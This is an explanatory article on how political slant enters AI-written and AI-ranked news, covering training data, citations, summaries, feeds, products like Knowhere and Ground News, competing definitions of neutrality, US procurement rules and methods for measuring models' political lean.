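# Reducing political bias in AI that writes and ranks news

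## How political slant gets into AI-written and AI-ranked news

Political slant, or political bias, is a systematic tilt of a text, a model or a ranking towards one political side. Readers have long looked for it in newspapers and broadcasters, but software now also selects, summarises, writes and ranks news articles. Much of the writing comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from huge collections of existing text. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports an international survey in which 10% of people said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year before, though only 1% called it their main source. Across 27 markets, the survey found that roughly half of these users do not regularly click through to the original reports, so the chatbot's version is often the only one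 they read. Most research on slant in such systems deals with the United States and with text in English.

### One story through the system

In 2018 the US government announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens, and California sued to stop it. If the government made the same announcement today, a reader might ask a chatbot about it.

Some of the slant enters during pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it web pages. If most of the pages that argue about immigration take one side, the model becomes more likely to produce that side's phrases and arguments. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political balance of the data for three model families with open training data (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia).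 They drew random samples of documents and used two language models to label each one left, right or neutral. About 95% were labelled neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the collection. The labelling missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true gap may be wider.

The same researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, rewording and repeating each statement until they had 2,160 answers to it. They compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with those in the documents and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. On restricting migration, the issue closest to the census question, the answers opposed restriction in every model family except Pythia. Ceron and colleagues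 point out that a correlation does not show that the data caused the positions. This correlation also rests on only eight points, and it will tend to be high whenever a left-leaning collection is compared with a left-leaning model, since both will favour welfare spending and oppose free-market policy.

In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers. It trains the model on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and often with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whoever writes or grades those examples helps decide whether a good reply about the census opens with the lawsuit or with the government's reasons. Ceron and colleagues could examine this stage in only one of the three families, OLMo 3. Political documents were rarer there, at about 2.5% of the total, but more lopsided. Left-leaning documents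 outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one in the example answers and by more than four to one in the preference data. The model's positions already leaned left before post-training, so in this one case post-training seems to have reinforced a tilt from pretraining.

Readers can seldom trace what a model has absorbed from its training data. In early 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on Canadian news from their training data, and 82% of the answers named no source.

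When an announcement is new, the system has to search for articles about it, and the model writes its answer from the handful retrieved. An outlet that the search does not return has no part in the answer. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 citations that models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 9% went to news outlets. Right-leaning outlets received 1.2% of Perplexity's news citations, 0.8% of Google's and 0.3% of OpenAI's, while left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3%. Centre outlets received the rest. News citations were also concentrated among a few outlets, with Reuters alone receiving 22.8% of OpenAI's. Yang could not tell whether the search engine, the model or something else produced the pattern.

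Some causes are commercial. For its analysis *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR ran 100 news queries through four AI tools. ChatGPT used the Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper, in 58% of its answers, the right-leaning Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with ChatGPT's maker, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies from using its content. Such contracts can produce a political slant that nobody intended. The test was small, and results varied widely between products. Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC for about half of the queries.

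The model next writes its summary, which can be slanted in two ways. Lexical bias comes from word choice, such as describing a bill as "stalled" rather than "put on hold". An editor can usually fix this within the sentence. Informational bias comes from which facts and quotations a writer includes or leaves out. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) illustrates it with a report that an Arizona group, after an unexpected call from Donald Trump, spent much of a day "scurrying to make travel arrangements". The detail may be true, but it makes the invitation look haphazard, and replacing "scurrying" with "hurrying" would remove little of that effect.

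In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) counted both kinds of slant by hand. They took 100 news events from 2010 to 2019, each covered by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, and hid the outlets' names from the annotators. Of the 1,727 slanted passages the annotators marked, 72% were informational, and almost half of those were in quotations, where a reporter can let somebody else supply the opinion. Before discussing a set of articles, two annotators often disagreed about where the slant lay, and they settled some disputes by checking whether the other outlets had also included the detail.

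Those were human journalists at three American outlets. But a model that writes a summary must also keep a few facts out of many, so it can hardly avoid the choices that produce informational bias, and it can only quote the people its sources quoted. A summary of the census story that quotes a Latino advocacy group and no supporter of the question leans left even if every word is accurate.

The last stage is the feed, where a ranking system decides whether readers who never asked about the census see the story at all. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological feed or the platform's ranked feed for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative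 political positions* (2026). The ranking raised the share of right-leaning content by 2.9 percentage points, according to the Australian university QUT, and it moved posts from news organisations down and posts from activists up. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several questions, but those who switched away from it did not move back to any comparable degree. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effect, so the result may reflect X in 2023 more than feeds in general. The ranking's rightward slant was also opposite to the slant in the training data and the citations, so auditing a single stage reveals little about what finally reaches the reader.

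### What a single scale leaves out

Most of these figures depend on placing documents, outlets or posts on a single left-right scale. In the United States, the left end roughly matches the positions of Democrats (more welfare spending, stronger environmental protection) and the right end those of Republicans (freer markets, stricter migration policy). Political scientists routinely use this scale because it lets them compare very large bodies of text. Ceron and colleagues also use it, but call it a simplification.

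A single left-right line hides the fact that politics has several dimensions. A voter who wants generous welfare and tough policing may be placed in the middle, next to someone who has no strong views on either. The line also treats the centre as an absence of politics, although centrism is a position that people argue for. Some views don't fit on the line at all. For example, someone who objects to every compulsory census question on privacy grounds agrees with neither camp about whether the census should ask about citizenship.

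Slant scores are harder to interpret for foreign outlets. Yang scored outlets by who shared their links on Twitter, using accounts matched to American voter records. On that measure, the Spanish newspaper El País, the Russian site rbc.ru and the Chinese portal sina.com.cn all count as left-leaning. The label describes the outlets' American audience, not their place in Spanish, Russian or Chinese politics.

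### Knowhere

In April 2018, a start-up called Knowhere opened a news site designed to counter slant. In Digital Trends' *The future of journalism?*, co-founder Nathaniel Barling described the problem as "house-spin", in which publications cover the same controversy very differently without printing anything untrue.

Two reports from Knowhere's launch, Vice's *A Startup Media Site Says AI Can Take Bias Out of News* and Mic's *AI startup seeks to create unbiased news* (2018), describe how the site produced its stories. Software looked for the stories that outlets were covering and people were sharing most, and editors made the final choice. The software then gathered reports from more than a thousand sources of varying politics into a database for each story. The founders had weighted every source for trustworthiness, so the New York Times and the right-wing site Breitbart did not count equally.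 Knowhere published a story only after at least five verified sources had covered the topic. The software used the database to draft a left, a right and an "impartial" version, and at least two human editors reviewed each story before it appeared. Staff labelled stories by political leaning to train the software. When they noticed that they were relying on the publication or author if the text gave no clue, they began judging the text alone.

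One of Knowhere's early stories was about the census, and its impartial headline was "US to add citizenship question to 2020 census". The left version had "California sues Trump administration over census citizenship question", and the right version "Liberals object to inclusion of citizenship question on 2020 census". All three headlines can be true at once. In the body, the left version quoted an organisation of Latino officials who feared "catastrophic consequences for Latinos and all Americans", while the right version cited Breitbart on "a more accurate estimate of the illegal alien population". The phrase "illegal alien" is a lexical choice, but nearly every other difference between the two versions is informational. The impartial headline is also selective, since it leaves out that anyone objected.

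Critics doubted Knowhere from the start. Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor at New York University, told Vice that the site was only rewriting other people's reporting by machine, and that she could not see how this was better than anything else. Vice's own reporter found that the three versions often barely differed. Barling conceded that absolute impartiality was nearly impossible, which was why he had people review everything, and he told Mic that bias could enter when editors chose the stories. A few months later, *Reading News From Knowhere in the Post-Truth World* (Vijay, 2018) credited the site for listing its sources under each story, ranked by trust, and for letting readers score each version for bias. But the site did not disclose how its software decided which parts of a report to include, and informational bias arises from that decision. Readers also had to recruit friends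 and share stories before they could score anything, so the feedback came from enthusiasts.

Accuracy is a good reason to give one outlet a higher trust weight than another. But if the outlets with low weights are mostly on one political side, the impartial version will draw mostly on the other, and the founders will have settled that before the first story runs.

Knowhere had planned to eventually drop the left and right versions and keep the impartial one. It then turned to newsletters. According to a company profile, The Web Radar's *Knowhere*, a national newsletter called The Brief began in December 2018 and reached over half a million subscribers. A local one for Florida's Treasure Coast followed in November 2019, and more than 36 in California from late 2020. Heinrichs's *Is This the Key to Eliminating Bias in the News?* describes a newsroom where software collated coverage from left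 to right and reporters rewrote it. In that article, Barling's evidence of success was that 40% of national readers and half of local subscribers read Knowhere every day, which shows demand for the product but doesn't test its balance. Rhodes has since become chief technology officer of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose a16z profile of him refers to "several million subscribers", which is hard to reconcile with the half million.

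### Ground News

Like Knowhere, Ground News draws on a wide range of outlets, but it shows readers the slant of the coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Business of Balance* (2025) reports that the site collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets and publishes about 30,000 AI-written summaries a day. A coloured bar above each list of articles shows the shares of left, centre and right outlets covering the story. When Florida moved to end school vaccine mandates, the site listed 69 articles, 55% from centre outlets, 37% from the left and 5% from the right. The labels come from three rating companies and are open to dispute. For example, the Associated Press counts as left on Ground News but as centre in Yang's data.

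Some evidence suggests that reading stories one side of the press has largely ignored can change readers' views. Curtis Bram, a political scientist, surveyed more than 1,200 subscribers before and after they read four such stories. Three changed nobody's mind, but the fourth, about the Biden administration limiting the entry of Cuban refugees, made Republican subscribers more favourable to open refugee policies. The evidence is limited because only one of the four stories had an effect, and the subscribers had already chosen a service that shows them news from both sides.

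Columbia Journalism Review's main objection is that Ground News's bar shows how coverage divides between political camps but not whether the coverage is accurate, and Ground News keeps its factuality ratings behind a paywall. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the founder of FactCheck.org, thinks people who ask for unbiased news actually want news that matches their own biases.

### Breadth of sources and removal of opinion

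Knowhere's approach is that a system should read outlets from the whole political spectrum and remove the opinion from what they wrote. Both steps address real causes of slant, but neither is sufficient, because of what the words mean.

An AI system can draw on a thousand outlets and still write a slanted summary if it uses mainly the facts that one side stressed. If it instead gives each side space in proportion to its share of the sources, the result depends on how many outlets each side has. If it gives each side equal space regardless of the evidence, it risks false balance, which means treating claims with unequal support as equally credible. In all of these cases, the summary still omits any fact that every outlet left out.

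An opinion filter removes sentences that express a judgement, but informational bias can consist entirely of accurate facts and faithful quotations, which the filter doesn't detect. Adding broader source material doesn't solve this, because it gives the system more true statements to choose from and the filter passes nearly all of them. The system still needs a rule about what a neutral account should contain, for example to decide whether California's lawsuit belongs in the headline about the census.

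## Deciding what neutral will mean

Editors, researchers and software developers have used at least six different rules for what makes an account neutral. Each one gives sensible results for some stories, but applied to the same story they often conflict. (A seventh standard, whether readers on both sides find the account fair, requires tests on readers.)

### Six rules

Under a rule of equal space, a summary of the census story would give the government's reasons as many sentences as California's objections. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021), a study of automatic summaries, traces the idea to moral arguments for correcting inequalities that people did nothing to deserve. In news, the rule stops one side from dominating just because more outlets support it, and an editor can check it by counting. But somebody has to decide how many sides there are, and if they choose two, a person who objects to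 every compulsory census question gets no space. The rule also gives each side the same space however weak its case is.

A second rule is proportional space, where each side's share of the summary matches its share of the source material. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) sets out this rule but declines to recommend any one notion of fairness over another. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) calls the first two rules "equal fairness" and "ratio fairness". It uses ratio fairness in its experiments, arguing that a summary should shorten its source without changing the balance. Most later researchers also measured fairness by proportion, according to *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024).

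Much of this research dealt with tweets and product reviews, where each text is one person's opinion and the proportions are some evidence of what people think. The proportions in a set of news articles are much weaker evidence, because they depend on who owns the outlets, what the search engine returned and how many editors reprinted the same agency report.

A third rule places the account at the midpoint between the two sides. This has some appeal because the account is then equally far from both. But a party could shift the "neutral" account toward its own position by making its demands more extreme. Some disputes also have no midpoint. For example, a census either asks about citizenship or doesn't.

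The fourth rule is that the system expresses no opinion of its own. This leaves the judgement to readers, and an editor can check each sentence for compliance. But the rule does nothing about informational bias, and even a bare fact can look like an opinion. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as support for 30%.

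The fifth rule, equal treatment of mirrored requests, compares two answers. If a chatbot writes a persuasive case for the citizenship question, it should write an equally good case against it when asked. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built this idea into their working definitions. It suits chatbots because users' requests often have a natural opposite. It is less useful for a news summary, which nobody has requested from either side. It also gives the wrong result when the evidence is lopsided, because a model shouldn't defend "vaccines don't work" as confidently as "vaccines work".

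The last rule weights each claim by the evidence for it. It is the only one of the six under which a side gains by being right. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and much of politics isn't about evidence. Researchers can estimate how many households would leave a census form blank because of a citizenship question, but they can't show whether a better count of citizens is worth that loss.

### Ten articles, several neutral summaries

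Suppose a system retrieves ten articles about the census: five from left-leaning outlets, three from centre outlets and two from right-leaning ones. A proportional summary would give 50% of its space to the left, 30% to the centre and 20% to the right. This matches the sources but leaves a 30-point gap between the most and least represented sides. Giving each side a third of the space would remove the gap, but the summary would no longer match the sources.

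The Wasserstein distance measures the size of that mismatch. Left, centre and right are placed on a line, one unit apart. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Turning 50/30/20 into equal thirds means moving 3.3 percentage points one step, from left to centre, and 13.3 points two steps, from left to right, so the distance is 0.033 × 1 + 0.133 × 2 = 0.30.

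The table compares five possible summaries. The last column gives the average position, with left at −1, centre at 0 and right at +1.

| Split (left/centre/right) | Gap between most and least represented | Distance from the sources | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 30 points | 0 | −0.30 |
| 41.7/31.7/26.7 | 15 points | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 33.3/33.3/33.3 | 0 points | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50/0/50 | 50 points | 0.30 | 0 |
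| 0/100/0 | 100 points | 0.70 | 0 |

The second row is a compromise that halves both errors. The last three rows all satisfy the midpoint rule, although one summary is all centrist material and another has none. No better arrangement exists. Moving a point of space one step to the right raises the average position by 0.01 and adds at most 0.01 to the distance. The sources average −0.30, so any summary that averages zero must be at least 0.30 away from them.

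The split among the sources doesn't show what the other three rules require. Any of the five summaries could be free of opinion. Testing for equal treatment requires a second request. If only the two right-leaning articles quote a document that settles a disputed fact, a summary weighted by evidence would lead with that document, even though only a fifth of the sources quote it.

The proportional target also depends on how the system counts reprints. If three of the five left-leaning articles reprint the same agency report and the system counts it once, there are now three left, three centre and two right sources. A faithful summary would then be 37.5% left, 37.5% centre and 25% right, although nothing about the story has changed.

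*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of summaries that each cover several news articles, uses the Wasserstein distance in this way. It also uses four other measures, because its researchers think no single metric captures fairness. To estimate a summary's shares, they run it through a program trained to label articles left, centre or right, and treat the program's confidence in each label as that label's share. This is a rough substitute, because 50% confidence that a summary leans left doesn't mean that half of its content does.

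### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues conclude from conflicts of this kind that true neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible. They argue that the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject, that the middle of the political spectrum is a position like any other, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. They also see technical obstacles, since people choose the training data and grade the answers, and a model whose answers vary at random can be neutral on average but slanted in a particular reply.

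These arguments show that no rule will look neutral from every standpoint, but not that all rules are equally partisan. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They also concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. Under this kind, the reasons for a principle can't depend on one view of the good life being better than another. A news system could aim for this by choosing its rules for reasons that both camps can accept, such as whether a reader can verify a claim.

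They propose eight approximations in place of the ideal. Four apply to a single answer, three to one system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the AI systems that people use.

| Approximation | What happens | Main drawbacks, according to Fisher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering directly | Can confuse users, or seem to endorse the fact it gives |
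| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody must define "reasonable"; answers get long; weak views can look strong |
| Output transparency | A label marks a biased answer as biased | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Similar requests get similar answers, whoever asks | Leaves no room for personalisation, and answers can still be slanted |
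| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leaning | May reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users may face contradictory answers, and unsafe systems may spread |

Refusal has little use in news, because leaving a story out is itself an editorial choice. A system that refuses requests from only one side is biased overall, even though each refusal looks harmless. Ground News's coloured bar is a form of transparency, and Knowhere's left, right and impartial versions were a small-scale attempt at diversity. Reflective neutrality differs from the other approaches because a feed that gives every reader their own side's version of events would count as neutral under it.

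Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations existing models used, mostly with questions about the United States. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8%. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, reports that ten models were tested and that open-source models were generally more biased. All of these models are now old. The grading was also weak, since GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time in a small sample.

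The questions about human rights are more informative. The researchers turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided beforehand that a model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers, and this counted as a fault, although the same behaviour counted as a success on the opinion questions. Anyone scoring a model for neutrality must first decide which questions are open, and that decision can be political. Fisher and colleagues list "Is climate change caused by human activity?" among the questions that are hard to sort.

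### False balance and the Los Angeles Times

A system that treats a settled question as open creates false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". Each statement in such an account can be accurate, but the layout misleads by implying that the evidence is evenly divided.

On March 3, 2025, the Los Angeles Times introduced Insights, a tool for articles that argue for a point of view. The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had said that he didn't want its opinion pages to be an echo chamber. In *A letter to readers* (2025), he presented Insights as a quick way to see a wide range of perspectives alongside the writer's own. The tool rated each article from left to right, summarised its argument and listed "different views on the topic". No editor checked the text before readers saw it. According to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying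 KKK*, the political ratings came from a partnership with the start-up Particle, and the newspaper used the AI search company Perplexity to identify an article's ideas.

Gustavo Arellano's column about the Ku Klux Klan in 1920s Anaheim, California, was one of the first articles to carry the tool's notes. The notes on different views included a claim that some local histories present the Klan of that time as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, and not as an explicitly hateful movement. They also included a claim that, according to critics, dwelling on the Klan's past influence distracts from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. A New York Times reporter noticed the notes, and the newspaper removed them a day after the tool's launch. It withdrew the tool only from that column and kept it on others, contrary to TheWrap's headline.

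Futurism reported that Arellano himself conceded the notes' claims were not exactly wrong. The first note ends, as quoted by TheWrap, with "minimizing its ideological threat", which could even be a criticism of those local histories. Some people at the newspaper thought the backlash was overblown, according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press report. But the note read as a defence of the Klan because it appeared beneath a column condemning the Klan, under a heading for different views. The format required a reply to every column, including this one, which had no reasonable reply.

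The tool's political ratings also had problems. When Matt Lewis, a columnist who calls himself a Reagan Republican, criticised the Trump administration's deportations, the tool rated his column "center-left". Lewis thought the column got this rating because it criticised Trump, and concluded that such labels mean very little.

Lewis nevertheless liked the tool and found its counterpoints "very fair". The newspaper didn't answer the Associated Press's question about how readers were responding, so nobody outside it knows how often the notes were useful or harmful. The Klan column shows that always requiring an opposing view fails on some subjects, but it isn't evidence that opposing views are a bad idea on tax or immigration.

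### Due weight and due impartiality

Wikipedia's editors and British broadcasters faced the same problem long before language models, and both adopted rules against giving every view equal space. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires "due weight", which means that an article should cover the significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, rather than their popularity with the public or Wikipedia's editors. The policy includes a test from Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. An editor should easily be able to find a majority view in standard reference works, and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. Views held by a tiny minority get no space outside articles about those views, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss whether the planet is flat.

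The Klan notes would probably have failed this test, because they attributed their claims to unnamed "critics" and "local historical accounts". A developer could build the same check into a summariser by requiring a named source for every opposing view. In the ten-article example, due weight is proportional space that counts only distinct, reliable sources. The political argument is then about which sources are reliable, as it was with Knowhere's trust weights.

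In Britain, the law requires television and radio news to show "due impartiality". Ofcom, the regulator, defines "due" in its Broadcasting Code as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. News must also meet a separate requirement of due accuracy. BBC Radio 4's Today programme was allowed to interview a dissenter on climate change, the former chancellor Nigel Lawson, but in 2018 Ofcom found that it had broken the accuracy requirement by failing to challenge his false claim that global temperatures had slightly fallen over the previous decade.

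Both rules rely on people to judge what is due in each case, and to answer complaints when they get it wrong. A system that writes thousands of summaries a day needs more explicit instructions. One workable approach is to weigh factual claims by the evidence and to treat the sides equally in disputes about values. In the census story, the system would report the best estimate of how many people the question would deter, whichever side that estimate helped. It would then explain with equal care why some people accept that effect and others don't. This approach is harder to apply when the two camps disagree about whether their dispute is over facts or values.

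### Does honesty lean left?

If the evidence favours one side more often, a system that follows it will seem to favour that side too. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes further, arguing that training models well necessarily makes them lean left.

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In Hagendorff's view, harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, and these aims match the moral priorities of the left. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity, and no major developer trains for those. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which puts a model at odds with people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such denial is more common on the far right. Hagendorff cites research in which training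 models to be more truthful made them lean further left. Hagendorff concludes that anyone who treats the lean as a defect is arguing against harmlessness and honesty, and that a model could look more neutral by giving false claims equal weight, but would then be less honest.

The argument about honesty is strong for questions that evidence can settle. If one party denies a well-supported finding, an accurate summary will contradict that party, and correcting this "bias" would make the summary worse. But evidence alone can't settle many political questions, such as the right level of income tax. All of Hagendorff's examples of misinformation also come from the right, and the article doesn't discuss claims popular on the left that the evidence contradicts.

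The argument about harmlessness is weaker, mainly because Hagendorff grants that a different kind of training could emphasise community, authority and sacredness, and that developers have not considered it. If so, the lean follows from the values developers chose, and they could have chosen others. Hagendorff also supports the left's values with studies linking left-leaning governments to lower inequality and better public health. Even if those links are causal, they are a reason to vote for such governments and don't justify favouring them in a news summary.

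Researchers also disagree about where the lean comes from. Hagendorff holds that it appears to enter during post-training and is not simply absorbed from the internet. Ceron and colleagues' findings point to the pretraining data instead. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also names training data as the likely cause, but doesn't test this interpretation of its results. Both explanations can be partly right. If much of the lean comes from which web pages developers collected, they can reduce it without making the model less honest.

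Hagendorff admits that many studies of political bias use poor methods, and that models lean right on some topics, but argues that so many similar findings can't all be wrong. Those findings are reasonable evidence that a lean exists, but much weaker evidence that it is inevitable. A model that gives left-leaning answers when asked for its own view can still describe a dispute fairly, as most journalists are expected to do. Hagendorff rejects neutrality, arguing that true neutrality would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm. Due weight implies neither, since it gives badly supported views less space or none.

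### The US government's definition

The US government has written its own definition into its purchasing rules. The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. This is close to weighting by evidence. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them.

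The second principle bans expressed opinion but makes an exception for transparency. It applies to what developers do intentionally, and outsiders can't fully know anyone's intentions, a problem Fisher and colleagues raised. The principle is also not even-handed, because the only dogma it names is one that its opponents associate with the left.

The implementing guidance, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed on December 11. (OMB is the White House budget office.) It repeats the principles without the reference to DEI, and it mentions "woke" only when citing the order's title, as Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers must supply at least:

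- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can request the model's hidden instructions or bias test results. The guidance gives paired political prompts as an example test, but it sets no passing score. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

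The order and the guidance are still in force, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies have put the guidance into practice in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published a draft contract clause in March 2026 that named DEI as a dogma. A revised draft in June dropped the reference but kept the principles, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A contractors' coalition still objected, arguing in its comments that firms that only resell or operate someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

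The GSA's current clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and it may suspend a model at any time.

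The Pentagon issued its own instructions a day later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instructions describe compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory and supply standard contract language for enforcing the principles. A developer that sells the same model to both buyers may therefore have to promise one buyer ideological neutrality and the other only reasonable efforts at accuracy.

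## Measuring a model's political lean

The White House's guidance does not set a passing score for political bias. Choosing one would be hard because the available tests measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same company's models. An OpenAI model treated opposing requests fairly evenly in one test, but a newer OpenAI model gave only left-leaning arguments in four out of five answers in another.

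### The Political Compass

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. In the Political Compass, an online test from 2001, respondents answer "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" to each of 62 propositions. A formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). In most studies that gave such tests to chatbots, the chatbots scored in the libertarian-left quarter.

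The test's owners keep its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and working backwards from the scores. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one. The remaining proposition, about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, affects neither. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other therefore moves its coordinate by an average of 1.11 points, compared with 0.47 for a social answer.

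The researchers then tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations, which differed in language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and the letters or numbers used to label them, among other things. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average. But changing the language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the wording and the answer format also had sizeable effects. In separate English runs, letting a model write a free answer before it picked an option also changed its position. A researcher who gives the test in only one form can't tell how much of the result comes from that form.

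Some answering habits look like political views. A model that ignores the propositions and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about +4.4 on the social axis, which is clearly authoritarian. A model that answers at random scores exactly at the centre on average. Debevc and colleagues removed most such effects by reversing the options and their labels and averaging the results. The smallest Gemma model then scored near the centre, but this apparent centrism was noise, since only half of its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as random answers would. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the economic answers pointed left.

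That larger model was also hard to move to the centre. When the researchers told it to answer as a centrist, its answers became milder but their direction changed little. It chose a "strongly" option for 21% of the economic propositions, down from 61%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left.

Even a careful version of the test only measures the position a model takes when it has to take one, and few people use a chatbot that way.

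### Partisan phrases

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, examined what models write when they can choose their own words. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants". He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared the models' use of these phrases with each party's.

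The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of frequencies differ. If p and q are a phrase's shares in the two sets and m is their average, the divergence is ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), summed over all phrases. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose Democrats say "estate tax" 90% of the time and "death tax" 10%, Republicans split 30/70, and a model splits 80/20. The model's divergence is 0.01 from the Democrats and 0.19 from the Republicans. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.18, and the negative result means the model's word choice is closer to the Democrats'.

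Every chatbot Rozado tested scored closer to the Democrats. To check the method, he applied the same phrases to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with the outlet ratings of AllSides, a company that labels publications from left to right.

A correlation of that size shows that the phrases can put outlets in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show what score a neutral text would get. Rozado also tested two models, one trained to lean left and the other to lean right. The left-leaning model used far more Democratic phrases, while the right-leaning one used only slightly more Republican ones. He suggests that the Democrats' phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. If so, a neutral text would also score as Democratic. The method measures only word choice, so it would miss a summary that used neutral language but left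 out one side's best fact.

Rozado used three other methods. He had the language model gpt-4o-mini label the policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rate how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures. He also gave the models three political questionnaires, ten times each. All three methods showed a left lean in the chatbots, so the phrase list alone is unlikely to have produced the result. For models that had only been pretrained, the questionnaires indicated centrism and the other methods a mild left lean. Rozado thinks the questionnaires may be wrong about these models because they often answer incoherently, which fits what Debevc and colleagues found in the smallest Gemma.

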